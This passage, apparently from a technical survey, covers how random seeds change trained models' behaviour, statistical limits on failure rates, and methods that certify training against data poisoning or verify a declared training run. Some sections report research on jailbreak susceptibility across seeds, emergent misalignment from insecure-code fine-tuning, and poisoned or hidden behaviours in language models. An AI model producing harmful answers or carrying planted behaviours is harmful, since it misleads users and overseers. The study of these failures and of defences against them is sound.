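Pretraining shows the same combination of stable averages and changing answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten seeds per size. The seed determined the starting weights and the composition of the batches. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, were clear outliers in which the loss had jumped suddenly during training. Fehlauer and colleagues found that models from different seeds come to agree fastest on frequent words and grammatical words such as "the", and more slowly on rare words and words that carry content.

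For some skills, an average across runs is misleading because each run either acquires the skill or doesn't. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a model with half a billion weights, replaced its last layers with random numbers 80 times, and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the runs split into two groups. One group had near-zero accuracy because the models never learned the answer format, while the other scored at or above chance. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs learned the format. A model three times as large learned it reliably from less data. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces such jumps to the moment when a model learns where in the text to find the information needed for a task.

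A few runs can easily miss a split of this kind. If one run in five fails, a set of three runs will include no failures about half the time.

Evidence on larger models is thinner because each run is so expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a preliminary stage of training on artificial data, using three seeds at 3 billion weights. The effect on every category of practical task had the same direction in all three runs, but on a grammar test it ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tunings of a model with 35 billion weights that differed only in the seed. Two scored close to 76 per cent and the third 68.7, a larger gap than any change of data or method in the study produced. All three models nevertheless reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length. Some properties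 are much more stable across seeds than others, so an assessor has to measure the property named in the specification.

Fine-tuning on smaller tasks can be just as variable. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compares five seeds on standard language tasks and reports a variance of 18.22 on one of them, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. No seed, including the popular choice 42, was best across tasks.

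### Safety behaviour across seeds

Safety behaviour also depends on the run. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination, then sent them 440 unsafe requests. In every combination, fine-tuning substantially increased the share of requests that the model fulfilled, so the direction of the effect is well supported. Its size is less certain, because in the most extreme case the same data and settings gave a share of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

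Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied an effect in which a model trained to write insecure code starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each and compared each one with a copy trained on secure code. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three showed it with only one seed. The significance threshold may explain part of this inconsistency. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the difference was 0.99 on a ten-point scale with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other, which was. Still, an assessor who tried only one seed might have cleared a model that showed a significant effect with the other.

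The largest of these experiments also covers pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 models with a billion weights each, using 25 datasets, three pretraining seeds per dataset and two seeds for the safety training that followed. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 adversarial prompts, and correlated the results between models. The correlation was 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 between models that shared a dataset but had different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 between models that differed in both. Which prompts got past a model's safety training therefore depended mostly on its pretraining run.

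Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed and starting weights. The correlation among the three runs was only 0.844, because rounding on the GPUs made them diverge. A new pretraining run may therefore need its own safety testing even if the developer changed nothing on purpose. However, these models are small, and nobody has done the same experiment with a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

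### What a clean set of runs can establish

Suppose a developer trains n models with different random seeds and all of them satisfy the property. Let p be the unknown share of all possible runs that fail. The chance of seeing n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, such luck is improbable. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which the chance is below 5 per cent, so the limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Solving for p gives:

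p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 20 clean runs the limit is 14 per cent, so up to about one run in seven could still fail. To claim a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, the developer needs 2,995 clean runs. The table applies the formula to the number of runs per setting in some of the studies above, as if every run had passed.

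| Clean runs | Share of failing runs not ruled out | Study with this many runs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Chang and colleagues |
| 5 | 45% | Fraser and colleagues |
| 10 | 26% | van der Wal and colleagues |
| 50 | 5.8% | D'Amour and colleagues |
| 80 | 3.7% | Zhao and colleagues |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | Jordan |

When some runs fail, the exact limit comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which applies the same reasoning to the chance of seeing so few failures. One failure in 20 runs raises the limit from 14 to about 22 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs learned by trial and error, warns against the simpler textbook formula based on the bell curve because it is unreliable near zero. With no failures, that formula gives a margin of error of zero, which would wrongly imply that 20 clean runs prove no seed will fail. In small experiments, the exact interval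 can be very wide. One bad run in three, as in the Greek fine-tuning, is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the procedure the developer will keep using. If the developer changes the data or the learning rate, the count restarts from zero. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell whether each run passed. For a small network, a verifier can check this, and the assessor should count a result of "unknown" as a failure. For a large network, the assessor has to rely on tests, which can miss failures.

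The computation needed rises quickly with the size of the model. Chang and colleagues mention a series of models with 7 billion weights in which each training run took about 15,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 2,995 runs would take about 45 million GPU-hours, or more than 5,000 years on a single GPU. Thousands of runs may be feasible for a small medical or control network, but for a large language model the realistic choice is to freeze one model and assess that.

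### Why picking the best seed spoils the estimate

A developer who has trained 20 models will want to release the best one. This is harmless if a verifier has proved the property for that model, because a proof, unlike statistical evidence, doesn't depend on how the developer found the model.

Suppose each of the 20 models fails on exactly 1 per cent of inputs, and the developer tests each on 300 random inputs. A given model has a 4.9 per cent chance of passing every test, in which case the formula puts its failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That would be an acceptable risk of error for one model. But if the tests are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 passes. A developer who releases any model that passes, and reports only its test, will therefore usually make a false claim, even though each calculation was correct.

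The simplest remedy is to choose the model on one set of inputs and test it on another. Jordan's experiment shows how much this can matter, since the best run on one half of the images was not even above average on the other half. The alternative is to require stronger evidence for every candidate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does this for instructions given to an AI system that screens requests. With N candidates, it divides the allowed chance of error by N. This works because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances of each error.

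For 20 models, 5 per cent becomes 0.25 per cent, and the number of clean tests needed for a 1 per cent limit rises from 299 to 597 per model. For 1,000 models, the number would be 986. The correction thus adds fairly few tests per model, but the developer has to count every candidate model, including those discarded early.

Selection also biases the estimate for the training procedure. If 19 seeds failed and one passed, the passing run is no evidence that the next run will pass. An assessor should ask how many runs there were and how each one turned out.

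### When the outputs are random too

The formula for clean training runs also applies to the sampled answers of a frozen language model. If 2,995 independent answers to a prompt contain no failures, the failure rate for that prompt is below 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

That may sound safe, but an AI agent that carries out a long task makes many choices in a row. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of failure and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 steps is:

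1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

To get this below 1 per cent, the developer would need a failure rate of about 0.001 per cent per step, and nearly 300,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate it. The same arithmetic applies when someone can repeatedly try to get a forbidden result. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops statistical limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, which matters when the agent should not be able to do the task.

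In practice, steps are rarely independent. As *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out, each step of an agent depends on what came before, so the 63 per cent could be too high or too low. The chance of failure per task could be as low as 0.1 per cent if all the failures happen in the same few tasks, or as high as 100 per cent if no task has more than one. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) starts from the worst-case bound, which is the sum of the steps' risks, and tightens it using measured dependence between pairs of steps. Its experiments only cover chains of up to three steps, so the problem remains for long tasks.

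Testing whole tasks avoids the difficulty. If an agent completes 299 tasks of 1,000 steps each without a failure, a developer can put the failure rate per task below 1 per cent, however the steps within a task depend on one another. This takes about as many steps as the 300,000 separate trials. The tasks themselves still have to be independent and resemble the ones the agent will get in use.

Randomness in training and in outputs can also combine. In the experiment by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness scores varied with the training seed even when sampling was off, and sampling added further variation. An assessor can't make up for too few training runs by collecting more outputs. If 10 per cent of runs produce a bad model, there is a 12 per cent chance that 20 runs contain none, however many outputs the assessor reads from each.

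### Statistical certificates for language models

Several recent methods use this reasoning to produce certificates for particular language models. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Plain sampling with the Clopper–Pearson interval gives an upper limit on this probability, but the lower limit is zero when no sampled answer is harmful.

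To get a better lower limit, they treat all possible answers as a tree. Each branch adds a piece of text, and the model supplies the probability of that piece. A search follows the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When it finds a harmful beginning, it adds the probability of that beginning to a running total. The total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search overlooks most of the tree, so this lower limit holds with certainty rather than with 95 per cent confidence.

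They compared the methods on three models, with a budget of 1,000 generated pieces of text per test. The search usually found a lower limit above zero, though it was often tiny, between about 10⁻³⁴ and 10⁻⁶. The upper limits from sampling were between 4 and 28 per cent, because the budget allowed only about ten to a hundred complete answers. The true value could be anywhere between the two limits. The method is therefore good at finding examples that show a model can produce a harmful answer, but it can't show that a model is safe. In most of the tests, "harmful" meant that the answer contained a word from a short list.

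*Lumos* (2025) gives lower and upper limits on the chance of a safe response when a prompt comes with a randomly chosen attempt to defeat the model's safeguards. With 50 attempts per prompt, one model's chance of responding safely was between 79 and 100 per cent on some prompts and between 0 and 21 per cent on others, which is enough to tell good cases from bad ones. For another model and prompt, the range was 4 to 95 per cent, which is hardly informative. *C-SafeGen* (2026) computes an upper limit on the risk of a model combined with its safeguards. When it certifies several configurations, it divides the allowed error among them.

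All these methods need something to decide which outputs count as failures. People are accurate but slow, so developers often use another language model as a judge, and judges make mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this. A small set of answers labelled by people shows how often the judge catches a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm. If the highest acceptable failure rate is a, a model exactly at that limit will get this share of flagged answers:

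false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × a

Suppose the judge detects 90 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good answers. It will flag 5 per cent of a perfect model's answers and 5.85 per cent of the answers from a model that fails 1 per cent of the time. Telling the two models apart requires knowing the false-alarm rate very precisely. If people label 100 good answers to estimate that rate, its standard error is about 2.2 points, far more than the 0.85-point difference between the models. Feng and colleagues include this uncertainty in their test, so the test rarely certifies a bad model, but it may be unable to certify a good one. Their main illustration uses an acceptable failure rate of 25 per cent, which is much easier to check than the rates that matter for serious harm.

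Statistical certificates, like proofs about fixed weights, stop applying when the developer updates the model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* therefore calls for measuring failure rates again after an update.

### What learning theory can promise

The methods so far check models after training. Learning theory instead concerns how much training data would make a good result likely whatever the seed. Its simplest bound adds up probabilities in the same way as the correction for picking the best of several models.

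Let H be the set of all models that training could return, and |H| the number of models in it. Call a model bad if it gives wrong answers on more than a share e of inputs. A bad model gets m independent training examples all right with a probability of at most (1 − e)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−e·m). The chance that any bad model in H does so is therefore less than |H| × exp(−e·m). To keep this chance below d, it is enough that:

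m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − d that every model in H that fits them all is wrong on at most a fraction e of inputs. This holds for any training seed, because the bound covers all of H at once.

This generality requires many more examples. The collision-avoidance networks from the verification competition have about 13,000 weights. At 32 bits each, that is 416,000 bits, so H contains 2 to the power of 416,000 models, and ln|H| is about 288,000. With e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the formula gives about 29 million independent examples. For a single model chosen before the test, |H| is 1 and 300 examples are enough. For the language model with 1.6 billion weights that Donaghy and colleagues released, the same calculation gives about 3.5 trillion.

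The bound also makes strong assumptions. The examples must be independent and correctly labelled, and they must come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, which is rarely certain in an open environment. The trained model must also get every training example right. A related bound allows training errors and limits the gap between a model's error on the training examples and its error in use. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point for the same small network would take about 1.4 billion examples.

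Training reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of weights, and tighter bounds use this fact instead of counting every combination. For example, if a developer fixes a compression scheme in advance and the trained network fits into 10,000 bits, the first formula gives a requirement of only about 690,000 examples. This can make the bound usable for small networks.

Even the tightest of these bounds limits only the average error over inputs. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is a head-on approach, and a collision-avoidance network gives the wrong advice in all of these but in no other encounters. Its overall error rate is 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of what the bound allows. Ruling out this failure requires a proof about head-on approaches specifically, either for one frozen network or for every network that training could produce.

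## Proving a property of every model a training procedure could produce

An ordinary verifier takes a range of inputs to a network and calculates which outputs could result. To apply the same idea to training, a verifier starts with whatever may vary, such as the training data, and calculates a range for every weight after each update. The final ranges enclose the reachable set, meaning all the final weights that training could produce under the stated assumptions. If a property holds for every combination of weights within the ranges, it holds for every model in the reachable set.

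Training is a much longer calculation than one run of the network, because it repeats the forward pass, the gradients and the update for every batch. Verifying it is also harder in principle. Verifying a single ReLU network is NP-complete, and *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) cites a proof that computing exact bounds on trained weights belongs to a class that most researchers believe is harder still. Practical methods therefore compute ranges for the weights that are wider than necessary.

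### Following ranges of weights through training

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, developed a general method of this kind. They wanted to know how much a model could change if somebody tampered with its training data, or if people asked a company to delete their records. The method allows three kinds of change, each affecting at most n training examples:

- Bounded changes. The inputs and labels of the affected examples shift by no more than a stated amount.
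- Removal. The affected examples disappear from the data.
- Replacement. Arbitrary new examples take their place. A single arbitrary example could have an enormous gradient, so the training program has to cut off every gradient at a fixed limit, and the guarantee covers only training that does this.

Each training step then has four parts. The verifier first runs the batch through the network, using ranges for the weights as well as for the inputs. It works backwards through the network to find a range for each example's gradient. Next it combines these into a range for the average gradient, assuming the worst about the n affected examples. With removal, for instance, a weight's average gradient is highest when the n examples with the smallest gradients are missing. Finally, it updates the limits on each weight:

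new lower limit = old lower limit − learning rate × highest possible gradient

new upper limit = old upper limit − learning rate × lowest possible gradient

After the last training step, the verifier runs a test input through the network for all possible final weights at once. If the lowest possible score of the predicted label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no allowed change to the training data could have altered the prediction. Sosnin and colleagues call such a prediction certified stable, and certified correct if the label is also right.

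The ranges are wider than they need to be, partly because the verifier picks the worst n examples separately for each weight, while a real attacker has to choose the same n examples for all the weights. The calculation also allows n changes in every batch, although the final guarantee is for n changes in the whole dataset.

### Why the ranges keep growing

A model with a single weight shows a more serious problem. Let the loss be (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. The gradient is w − 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step computes:

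new w = w − 0.1 × (w − 1)

In one step, two runs that start at 0 and 0.2 move to 0.1 and 0.28. Each step multiplies the difference between them by 0.9, so it shrinks from 0.2 to 0.18, and after 100 steps it is about 0.000005.

A verifier given only that w starts between 0 and 0.2 gets a very different result. The gradient lies between −1 and −0.8, so the new lower limit is 0 + 0.08 = 0.08 and the new upper limit is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The width of the range grows from 0.2 to 0.22, and every later step also multiplies it by 1.1. After 100 steps the width is more than 2,700, about 13,800 times what it was at the start.

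This happens because the old weight appears twice in the update, once on its own and once inside the gradient. The upper limit of 0.3 combines a weight of 0.2 with the gradient for a weight of 0, and no run can have both. Interval bounds had the same problem with the absolute-value network earlier, because they treated its two hidden units as independent. In this tiny model, rewriting the update as 0.9w + 0.1 fixes the problem, since w then appears only once and the interval calculation gives the right width. In a real network, each gradient depends on all the weights through many layers, so no such simple rewriting exists.

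If the starting weight is fixed, the first range has zero width, but possible changes to the data soon widen the later ranges. Suppose the right answer in the example could be anything from 0.99 to 1.01. The weights that real training could reach span at most 0.02, however long it runs, but the interval bounds are about 0.03 apart after 10 steps and 276 apart after 100.

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024), an earlier interval method, analyses this growth for simple loss functions with a single minimum. Training on ranges starts to diverge once the best weight lies inside the range, because the gradient could then be positive or negative and the verifier can't determine which way the weight will move. The paper recommends few steps and a small learning rate. In the one-weight example, though, a smaller learning rate helps only if training doesn't then need more steps. Halving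 the rate and doubling the number of steps increases the growth slightly, to about 17,300-fold.

### The method holds the randomness fixed

Sosnin and colleagues assume that the starting weights, the order of the data and the training settings are fixed, which removes most of the randomness that makes training runs differ. Their method covers every allowed version of the dataset, but only for one seed, so a developer who retrains with a new seed needs a new certificate. Certificates can vary a lot between seeds. In one *FullCert* experiment reported in *MIBP-Cert*, the share of test points with a certified correct prediction averaged 71.5 per cent across seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points.

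In a footnote, Sosnin and colleagues say their framework could relax the assumptions, but this would take more computation and give looser bounds. The two-example model that ended at w = 1.25 or w = 1.75, depending on the order, gives an idea of how much looser. A verifier that isn't given the order has to allow for either example at each step. After one step, it correctly bounds w between 0.5 and 1.5. After the second, it bounds w between 0.25 and 2.75, a range five times as wide as the true one, so it can no longer prove that w ends below 2.

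Unknown starting weights cause another problem that more precise arithmetic wouldn't fix. The absolute-value network has two hidden units, which multiply x by 1 and −1. A run with another seed might end with −1 and 1, which gives the same function with the units swapped. The narrowest pair of ranges that contains both solutions lets each weight vary from −1 to 1. Those ranges also include a network with both weights at 0, whose output is always 0, so the verifier can't prove that the output at x = 1 is at least 0.5, even though both trained networks output 1. A method that covered all seeds would have to represent such solutions separately, and a larger network has an enormous number of ways to reorder its units.

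A more practical option is to use this kind of proof to cover changes to the data and the statistics from the previous section to cover the random seeds. A developer could run the method with 59 random seeds. If it certifies the property every time, then with 95 per cent confidence it would certify the property in at least 95 per cent of all runs.

### What interval methods have certified

The experiments of Sosnin and colleagues used small models or the last layers of somewhat larger ones.

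| Task | Weights that the method follows | Examples in the dataset | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two crescents of points | 10 weights of a linear model | 128 | 64 | 7 |
| Household electricity use | A network with 50 hidden units | 2,049,280 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | A linear model with 32 inputs | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3 |
| Retina scans | The last layer of an image classifier | 97,477 | 6,000 | 2 |
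| Steering a car | The last layers of a driving network | 31,573 | 10,000 | 2 |

The experiments use very large batches and short training runs, with three steps for the digits and about 200 for the electricity model. A large batch helps because n altered examples make up a smaller part of it, and a short run gives the ranges less time to grow. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes. Tasks with many classes are also difficult, because the usual loss function for them has loose interval bounds.

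Within these limits, the method still gave a useful bound on the error for the electricity data when every example in a batch could change slightly. For the retina scans, a classifier was trained without one kind of abnormality and then fine-tuned on scans that showed it. Its certified accuracy stayed above that of the original classifier until about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch could have wrong labels. The certified benefit of fine-tuning was more fragile when the images themselves could change, and about 500 altered scans were enough to erase it once each pixel could shift by more than 0.02.

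With little data, the bounds quickly become useless. When an attacker could flip a single label in the two-crescents data, the ranges the method computed for the ten weights added up to 339.7. The *FullCert* verifier did somewhat better on a similar task, certifying 75 per cent of predictions as correct when small changes could affect every training point and the test point. It certified 60 per cent when distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens, a task where guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

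Sosnin and colleagues report that interval calculations typically increase running time by less than a factor of two. The slowdown varied more in an earlier version of the work, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), where a step took 53 seconds instead of 42 for the driving network, but 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10 for the retina scans.

These programs also use ordinary rounded arithmetic. Lorenz and colleagues accept that this could make their implementation unsound, but expect the effect to be negligible. That is plausible when the ranges are much wider than any rounding error. But training can amplify rounding errors, so a strict proof about a training run on a real machine would have to include them in the ranges.

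### Exact bounds and their cost

A verifier can write the operations as equations and give them to an optimisation solver, instead of passing ranges from one operation to the next. The equations use the same variable for the weight being updated and the weight in the gradient, so the solver cannot give them different values. The result is a mixed-integer problem, in which some variables are real numbers and others are yes-or-no choices, such as whether a ReLU is active or whether an attacker has changed an example.

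*MIBP-Cert* does this for one training step at a time. For each weight, it solves one problem to find the lowest possible value and another to find the highest, then starts the next step from the resulting ranges. The ranges can now shrink as well as grow. On the crescents, with 100 training points and a network of about 100 weights, it certified 81.4 per cent of predictions as correct under the largest data changes, compared with 71.5 per cent for *FullCert*. Under the smallest changes, all the methods reached about 83 or 84 per cent. The extra precision increased the running time from 0.01 to 19 seconds per pass through the data.

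The same work also applies certification to a problem without attackers. A survey of 714 older adults had missing answers about mental health, and the researchers checked whether any way of filling them in could change a model's predictions. For 98.6 per cent of test cases, none could. However, the model was right only 56.3 per cent of the time, so the certificate mostly guaranteed the stability of a rather poor model.

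Bounding several steps together is even more precise, because the solver also keeps track of how the weights depend on one another between steps. Sosnin and colleagues measured this on the ten-weight model, which took 14 steps to train.

| Method | Steps solved together | Total width of the ten ranges | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Exact equations | 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
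| Exact equations | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact equations | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The last row is exact because, for each limit, flipping one of the labels makes the weight reach it. Sosnin and colleagues confirmed this by trying all 128 possible flips. For a problem this small, retraining 128 times is easier than using a solver. Solvers become worthwhile when the changes are continuous or when there are too many combinations to try, as with five flips, which can be chosen in about 265 million ways.

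*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) went further and put the whole training run and the final test into a single problem. The method is sound and complete, so given enough time, it finds the most damaging allowed attack and proves that no other attack does more damage. The models tested had a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training points. On the crescents, the solver finished within the one-hour limit only when the attacker could flip fewer than six labels. With more flips, it still returned a valid bound, though not the exact one. The interval methods certified none of the predictions in these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues state that even their exact method covers only one seed.

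The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the number of hidden units times the batch size times the number of steps. For the electricity model, that would be 50 × 10,000 × 200, or about 100 million, and in the worst case each one doubles the search. Solvers usually avoid most of this search, but larger batches, which tighten interval bounds, make exact bounds harder to compute. In the first two steps of one *MIBP-Cert* experiment, the solver explored 36 branches with batches of 10 and 174,552 with batches of 100.

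### Voting among separately trained models

Some guarantees about training data don't require analyzing the training process. A developer can divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each part, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Changing one training example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on a label, and 60 predict A while 35 predict B. An attacker who controls a model can switch its vote from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. Twelve changed examples narrow the gap from 25 to 1, so A still wins. In general, the result can withstand k changed examples if the gap is at least 2k + 1. This holds even if one bad example gives the attacker complete control of a model, so it applies to models of any size, trained in any way.

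The voting method gave a stronger guarantee than Abstract Gradient Training in every digit experiment that Sosnin and colleagues compared. But it used 3,000 models and about 20 hours of computing, while Abstract Gradient Training used one model and a few seconds. Each voting model also learns from only a small part of the data. The guarantee assumes that retraining on an unchanged part produces exactly the same model, which requires fixed seeds and deterministic hardware.

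Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended voting to language models. One changed piece of generated text affects everything after it, so guaranteeing each piece separately is not enough. Many changes are also harmless, such as beginning advice on cleaning a kitchen with "To" instead of "You", but advice to mix bleach with ammonia instead of water is dangerous. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means no piece of the text changes, from validity, which means an attacker can't make the model produce a particular harmful text.

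They certified that an AI agent's calls to other software would remain valid if an attacker altered up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset. For models trained on human preferences, they certified that the first eight pieces of text would stay the same. In tests with real attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. The main obstacle is the computation needed to use the method, since every model has to process every request. The developer can save time by training only part of each model separately, but this weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to harmful texts that somebody has listed.

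### Differential privacy

Randomness is an obstacle in most of these proofs, but differential privacy depends on it. A random training procedure is differentially private if changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any outcome. If A and B are two datasets that differ in one example, and S is any set of possible models, the definition requires:

P(training on A gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on B gives a model in S) + δ

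Here ε measures how much the probabilities may differ, and δ allows for a small chance of failure. The standard method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds enough random noise to the total to hide any one example's contribution.

S can be the set of models that violate a specification. Suppose training on clean data produces such a model 1 per cent of the time, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. After an attacker changes one example, the probability is at most 1.11 per cent. After ten changes it is at most 2.7 per cent, because the factor e^ε applies once for each change. After 50 changes the limit is above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing.

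The guarantee covers random seeds because its probabilities already include them. However, it only compares one dataset with another, so a procedure can be perfectly private and still produce a bad model 30 per cent of the time on clean data. The developer has to establish the original 1 per cent in some other way, for example by training and checking many models. The guarantee also conflicts with reproducibility, because publishing the seed so that outsiders can repeat the run reveals the noise and removes the privacy protection.

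Developers can instead train without noise and add it to the model's predictions. They often have to add a lot, because they must assume that one person's data could change any prediction completely. Sosnin and colleagues use their ranges of weights to show that one person's data could not change many of the predictions, which therefore need less noise. Accuracy stayed close to the noise-free model's at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the usual approach allowed. The theorem behind this result, from *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), again assumes fixed starting weights.

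### Training a network that is easy to verify

*FullCert* uses "certified training" to mean a proof about the training process, but most researchers use it to mean a way of training that makes the finished network easier to verify. In the usual sense, the program calculates bounds at each training step on the network's output for a region of inputs around each training example. The loss penalises the worst output within those bounds, instead of only the output for the example itself. Training therefore favours tight bounds as well as good behaviour.

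*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains and verifies a network at the same time. The network is part of a safety proof and has to separate the states a machine can reach from the unsafe ones. The method uses intervals and also zonotopes, shapes that represent how several quantities vary together.

A penalty in the loss doesn't guarantee that the trained network will have the desired property, as the Lego car experiment showed, so each trained network still needs its own proof.

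Even so, this suggests the most practical way to get a guarantee for every seed, which is to make verification the last stage of the training procedure and discard any model that doesn't pass. Every model the procedure releases then has the property, and nobody has to calculate the reachable set of weights. If 80 per cent of runs pass, the developer needs an average of 1.25 runs per released model. The method works only for properties and networks that a verifier can handle, and nothing guarantees that any run will pass.

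### Proofs about the training algorithm

Another approach is to prove that the training program is correct, as the Certigrad project did in 2017 for its gradient estimates. This took specialist work, which AI systems have since begun to automate. *ProofLoom* (2026) describes AI agents that take a published training algorithm, its convergence theorem and the original proof, and write a version in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. If they get stuck on a proof, the agents may prove a missing fact, try another route or change their formal description of the algorithm. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) includes a machine-checked convergence proof for an accelerated form of gradient descent, in 7,384 lines of Lean. *TorchLean* (2026) formalises neural networks themselves.

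As such proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk comes from the formal descriptions they rely on. *ProofLoom* notes that one algorithm can have several formal descriptions. A person still has to check that the chosen one matches the code that runs on the GPUs, including its rounding.

When the loss has a single minimum, a convergence theorem can help prove how the trained model behaves. In the example with the loss (w − 1)²/2, training from any starting weight between −10 and 10 brings w within 0.0003 of 1 after 100 steps. A verifier then only has to check weights between 0.9997 and 1.0003, and the result holds for every seed that starts training between −10 and 10. The theorem proves that every such run meets a specification requiring w to be at most 1.1 and fails one requiring w to be at most 0.9.

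The loss of a neural network has many minima, and different seeds lead to different ones. Convergence theorems for such functions typically show only that the gradient becomes small, which can happen at a good solution, a bad one or a point that is not a minimum. Even a theorem that guaranteed the lowest possible loss would apply only to an average over the training examples. Like the bounds from learning theory, it could not rule out wrong advice in head-on approaches, especially if the training data contained none.

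## Checking that a training run was carried out as declared

The proofs so far concern how a trained model behaves, but sometimes people also need evidence of how somebody else trained it. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe an education start-up that pays a larger company to fine-tune a language model with 70 billion weights on its teaching material. The start-up hired the company because it lacked the computing power to do the training itself, so it can't repeat the training to check whether the company skipped some of the work or planted a hidden behaviour. Scientists who want to rely on a colleague's result have a similar problem, as would governments that agreed to limit the training of powerful models and wanted to check compliance.

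### Why comparing final weights fails

An auditor can check a training run by repeating it and comparing the final weights. Runs with different seeds end in different weights, so the trainer has to disclose the seed and the order of the data. This isn't enough if the auditor uses different hardware. Srivastava and colleagues fixed the seed and software version and switched on the deterministic settings, but models trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU still diverged from one another.

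Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show how this starts with a sum of four products:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

Two working GPUs can return different results for the same calculation. In one calculation whose exact answer is 0.002, an A100 returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0, because they add and round differently. Such differences grow over thousands of training steps, so a mismatch in the final weights doesn't show that anybody cheated.

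Short stretches of training are much easier to compare. If the auditor starts from the trainer's weights at step 5,000 and applies the same 50 batches, rounding differences have little time to grow, and the result should be very close to the trainer's weights at step 5,050. Hengrui Jia and colleagues used this idea in 2021 in proof-of-learning, in which the trainer logs intermediate weights and an auditor re-runs parts of the training.

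### Committing, drawing and re-running

Most later methods follow the same basic procedure:

1. The trainer declares the data, code, settings and seed.
2. During training, the trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. Each one holds the weights and whatever else the program needs to resume from that point. The trainer commits to the checkpoints by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the files.
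3. The auditor draws some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
4. For each of these segments, the auditor loads the checkpoint at the start, re-runs the declared steps and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

The trainer can publish a single hash that covers every checkpoint. A program hashes each checkpoint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and changing any checkpoint would change its final hash. To prove later that a checkpoint belongs to a run with a million checkpoints, the trainer needs to show only about 20 hashes.

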